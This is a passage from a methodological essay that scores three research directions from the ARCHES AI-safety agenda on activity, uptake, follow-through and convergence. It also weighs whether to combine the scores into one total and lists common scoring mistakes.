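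Later work by the ARCHES authors addresses the worry behind Direction 29 more than its theory. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls for fundamental research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to preserve human values and influence in a whole society of people and machines. It also quotes Critch's estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, mostly because automated industries come to sustain an economy without people. The estimate comes from *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), which proposes countering the trend by building up industries that are specific to humans, starting with health care. A commenter on that post didn't see how encouraging such industries would work in practice, which is roughly what a theory of human-compatible equilibria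 ought to explain.

### Three completed cards

| Entry | Direction 1 | Direction 12 | Direction 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside uptake | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Author follow-through | Not known | 2 | 1 |
| Convergence | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Citations alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direction 1, transparency and explainability, gets the top score for activity without a count, since researchers publish far more than a few dozen papers on it each year. It also gets the top score for convergence, because several groups were building tools for it before 2020. Author follow-through is unknown. None of the four later papers traced above is about interpretability, but a score of 0 would require checking both authors' complete publication lists.

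Three works are enough to give Direction 12, open-source equilibria, a 2 for activity: the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell, a paper from the same year on agents that can see only how similar they are to each other, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Tennenholtz had proved that program games allow any achievable outcome in which every player does better than they could guarantee alone. The 2024 paper examines how many of these outcomes can be reached by programs that usually decide what to do by simulating the opponent. It builds on Tennenholtz's work and a 2019 paper, and it cites Critch, Dennis and Russell for the idea of transparent institutions. Convergence is 3 because several groups were working on the question before ARCHES. Follow-through is 2 because Critch was continuing his own work from 2016.

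Direction 29 scores 2 for activity, based on Lo and Zhao, Mohseni, and a third 2026 model of human and AI populations that Lo and Zhao describe. It scores 2 for convergence because the first two papers build on other sources. It scores 1 for follow-through because there is work that shares the concern but does not develop the equilibrium theory.

Outside uptake, the entry a funder probably cares about most, is unknown for all three. To score it 0, someone would have to read every passage that cites ARCHES and interview people who work on the topic without citing it.

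The last row gives one point for a single scholarly work whose citing passage names the direction, two points for two to four such works, and three for five or more. None of the passages coded so far names a direction, so all three directions score 0. Direction 1 scores 0 here but 3 for activity because the two scores measure different things. The zeros are still misleading, because seven of the eleven known citing works have not been coded yet. Under the rules for the other entries, each zero would be "not known".

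Giving every direction all eleven citations would produce another tie, this time near the top. Neither method can distinguish a field with many papers from one with only a few.

### Does the order hold?

Direction 1 ranks first on activity, and Directions 12 and 29 tie for second. The least certain judgement behind this ranking is that models of whole populations count towards Direction 29. They probably do, because the definition in ARCHES mentions population equilibria, but a stricter scorer could require a model of a particular person whom someone might replace, as in the story of Alice and her blog. Without the three population-level models, Direction 29's activity score would become "not known", since a search for one phrase can't justify a 0. Direction 12 would then be second alone for now.

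Dropping the authors' own work has the opposite effect. Direction 12 loses the 2022 paper, which leaves it with two works and a score of 1, and Direction 29 moves ahead with its score of 2. But a scorer who also counted *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, which is about how agents reason about themselves, would keep Direction 12 at 2.

The ranking on follow-through is no more certain. ARCHES proposed starting with the case of one person and one AI system, which the 2022 paper doesn't analyse. If a strict scorer gave the paper a 1 for that reason, Directions 12 and 29 would tie. Follow-through measures only the authors' own work, so excluding that work would leave nothing to score.

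Direction 1's first place on activity is the only result that holds under every change. Because Direction 1 has a convergence score of 3, we can infer very little about ARCHES from that result.

### One number or four?

There is a decent case for combining the entries. A funder with one grant to give has to rank the options somehow. A reader who sees four entries will combine them anyway, with weights that nobody else can check, while a published formula at least lets others criticize it.

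O'Brien and colleagues provide a precedent with their "promise" score, which multiplies importance by tractability because they thought an area should do well on both. Ratings of 5 and 2 have the same sum as two ratings of 3.5 but a lower product, 10 instead of 12.25. O'Brien and colleagues also handled missing knowledge sensibly. They let respondents answer "I don't know", and they left areas with two or fewer ratings on either question out of the ranking instead of giving them a low score.

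In O'Brien and colleagues' results, experts rated eight areas as highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. Some of these areas concern a deep understanding of how models work, which is close to Direction 1. O'Brien and colleagues reported the eight areas separately because a low product of the two ratings would have made them look unpromising even to a funder with far more money and time.

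A total for ARCHES would be harder to defend. Importance and tractability are both reasons to fund an area, whereas convergence is a reason to give ARCHES less credit, so it would have to be subtracted. Each "not known" could be anything from 0 to 3. Even if every known score is final, the totals are:

| Direction | Calculation | Possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + (0 to 3) + (0 to 3) − 3 | 0 to 6 |
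| 12 | 2 + (0 to 3) + 2 − 3 | 1 to 4 |
| 29 | 2 + (0 to 3) + 1 − 2 | 1 to 4 |

The ranges overlap so much that any of the three directions could come first. If the scorer treated "not known" as 0, the totals would be 0, 1 and 1, and Direction 1 would come last partly because nobody had gone through the authors' publication lists. The equal totals for Directions 12 and 29 would also hide that Critch worked on Direction 12 and left Direction 29 mostly to others.

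The entries should therefore stay separate for now. Combining them into a total would make more sense once every entry is known, but only if the scorer sets the weights before seeing the results.

### Common failures

Four mistakes are easy to make with such a card, and each leaves a trace that a reader can look for.

- Matching topics too loosely. Almost every direction then gets a 2 or 3 for activity, and the scorer can't say which question a given paper answers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, shares the worry behind Direction 29 but isn't a theory of equilibria. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES and elsewhere recommend research on "mutual simulation and transparency". That resembles Direction 12, but neither of the citations described above credits ARCHES with it.
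- Crediting ARCHES with the growth of a field. The sign is a high score for outside uptake with no passage, email or interview behind it, usually next to a high score for convergence.
- Treating silence as failure. The card is then full of zeros without search dates, and "not known" hardly appears.
- Choosing only directions that did well. The card covers popular topics and leaves out ones like Direction 21, and nobody can say how the scorer chose them. Directions 1, 12 and 29 are a poor sample too, since the first was already popular and the other two are close to Critch's own research. A fair picture needs all 29 cards, or a random draw.

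### Where to start when time is short

Someone with only a few days should begin by reading the citing passages. One reading covers framing influence and all 29 directions, and it can turn up direct evidence of outside uptake, which counting papers or searching for earlier work cannot. If no passage names a direction, its outside uptake stays "not known".

The next step is to look for work from before 30 May 2020 on each direction named in the passages. This takes perhaps an afternoon per direction. Interviews can wait until a particular project's origin is worth tracing.
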